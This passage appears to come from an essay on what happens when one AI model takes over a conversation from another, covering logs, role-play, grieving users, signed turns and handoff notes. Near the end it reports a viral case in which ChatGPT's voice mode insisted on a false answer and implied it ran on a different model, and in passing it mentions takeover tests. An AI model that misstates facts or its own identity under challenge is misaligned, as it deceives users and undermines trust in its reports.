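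The reply to the user doesn't need to mention the model, but the company's log needs to record it. If the assistant made a wrong booking, the company has to find out which model made it and whether that model made the same mistake with other customers.

### A relationship or a role

If the model changes while a user is practicing Portuguese with an assistant that plays Marta, the owner of a Lisbon café, the later model can carry on as Marta. The user set up the role and knows it is fiction, so this misleads nobody, and announcing the model change would only spoil the exercise.

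It is different if the user has spent weeks telling the assistant about her late father, who grew up in Lisbon. As the protests over GPT-4o and Replika showed, some people care more about which model they are talking to than about any single answer. The later model should keep what she has told it and the way she likes to talk. It shouldn't claim to remember conversations that it has only just received as text, or imitate its predecessor so closely that she can't tell anything has changed. If the service has told it about the handoff, it could write:

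> I can read what you wrote about your father and why this trip matters to you. A newer model is answering now, so I may sound a little different. Would you like to keep planning the day in his old neighborhood?

This should sometimes wait. If she has just written that she can't cope, the reply should deal with that first, and a label beside the message can show the change of model. In October 2025 OpenAI also added a section to the Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could increase isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The later model should therefore not compete with its predecessor for her affection. For example, it should not promise that it will never leave her, because the provider will probably retire it too.

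### When the user asks "did you say that?"

Suppose the user asks in turn 5, "Did you tell me 48 hours?" The later model can see the sentence in turn 2 but can't see who wrote it. As the tests of self-recognition showed, it usually can't work this out reliably from the text. But it can still give a true answer:

> Yes, the assistant's earlier answer in this chat said 48 hours. I can't tell whether the same model wrote it, because I only see the text. The deadline in the hotel's terms is seven days, so that's the one to go by.

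"Yes" is right because she is asking about the assistant. She probably wants to know whether she misread the answer or whether someone will stand by it, and a bare "no" would suggest that she made the mistake. The second sentence is necessary only if she seems to care which model wrote the answer. Someone who asks "did you say that?" in the middle of a booking doesn't need it.

If the service has shortened the history and turn 2 is missing, the model should instead say, "I can't see that answer in the part of the conversation I have, but it may have come earlier. Could you paste it here?" If the full history is there and turn 2 says 72 hours, the model should quote it rather than agree with her out of politeness.

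Models can also be wrong about which model is running. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, September 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" contains three e's and implied that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass hard questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so. A model should therefore name itself only if the service has supplied the name. If the company keeps the name confidential, the model can honestly say "I can't share which model this is", but it would be dishonest to name a different model.

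### What the service has to supply

A model can accurately say which model wrote an earlier answer only if the service gives it that information. The simplest way is to label each assistant turn with the name of the model that wrote it, in a form the next model can read.

A name in the text proves little, though, because developers can write assistant turns by hand. Providers could solve this with a digital signature, a code that only they can produce and that no longer matches if someone edits the answer.

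The service should also give the later model a short handoff note:

> A different model wrote the assistant's turns up to turn 2. Turn 2 contains a 48-hour refund deadline without a source and a promise to send a reminder. The log has no record of a reminder or a booking. These points need checking before anyone relies on them.

The note should come from the service's own logs where possible, since a model that summarizes its own work may leave out an important mistake. The provider should send it with the full history, because GPT-5.4 did worse in takeover tests when structured notes replaced the history. The evidence for a bare notice is thin, since it barely helped Opus with coding problems and that test did not cover refund rules or promises. A note could also make the later model too quick to reject good answers, so the provider should test it on conversations in which the earlier model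 was right as well as on ones with errors.

Finally, the user needs a visible, unaltered record of the conversation. If the company corrects turn 2, it should leave the original text in place and add a dated correction beside it. Without the original, turn 3 may no longer make sense, and the user can't show why she booked the room. Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had said because they had taken a screenshot. When they emailed it to the airline, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A customer who trusts the chat window to keep its history may not think to take a screenshot.
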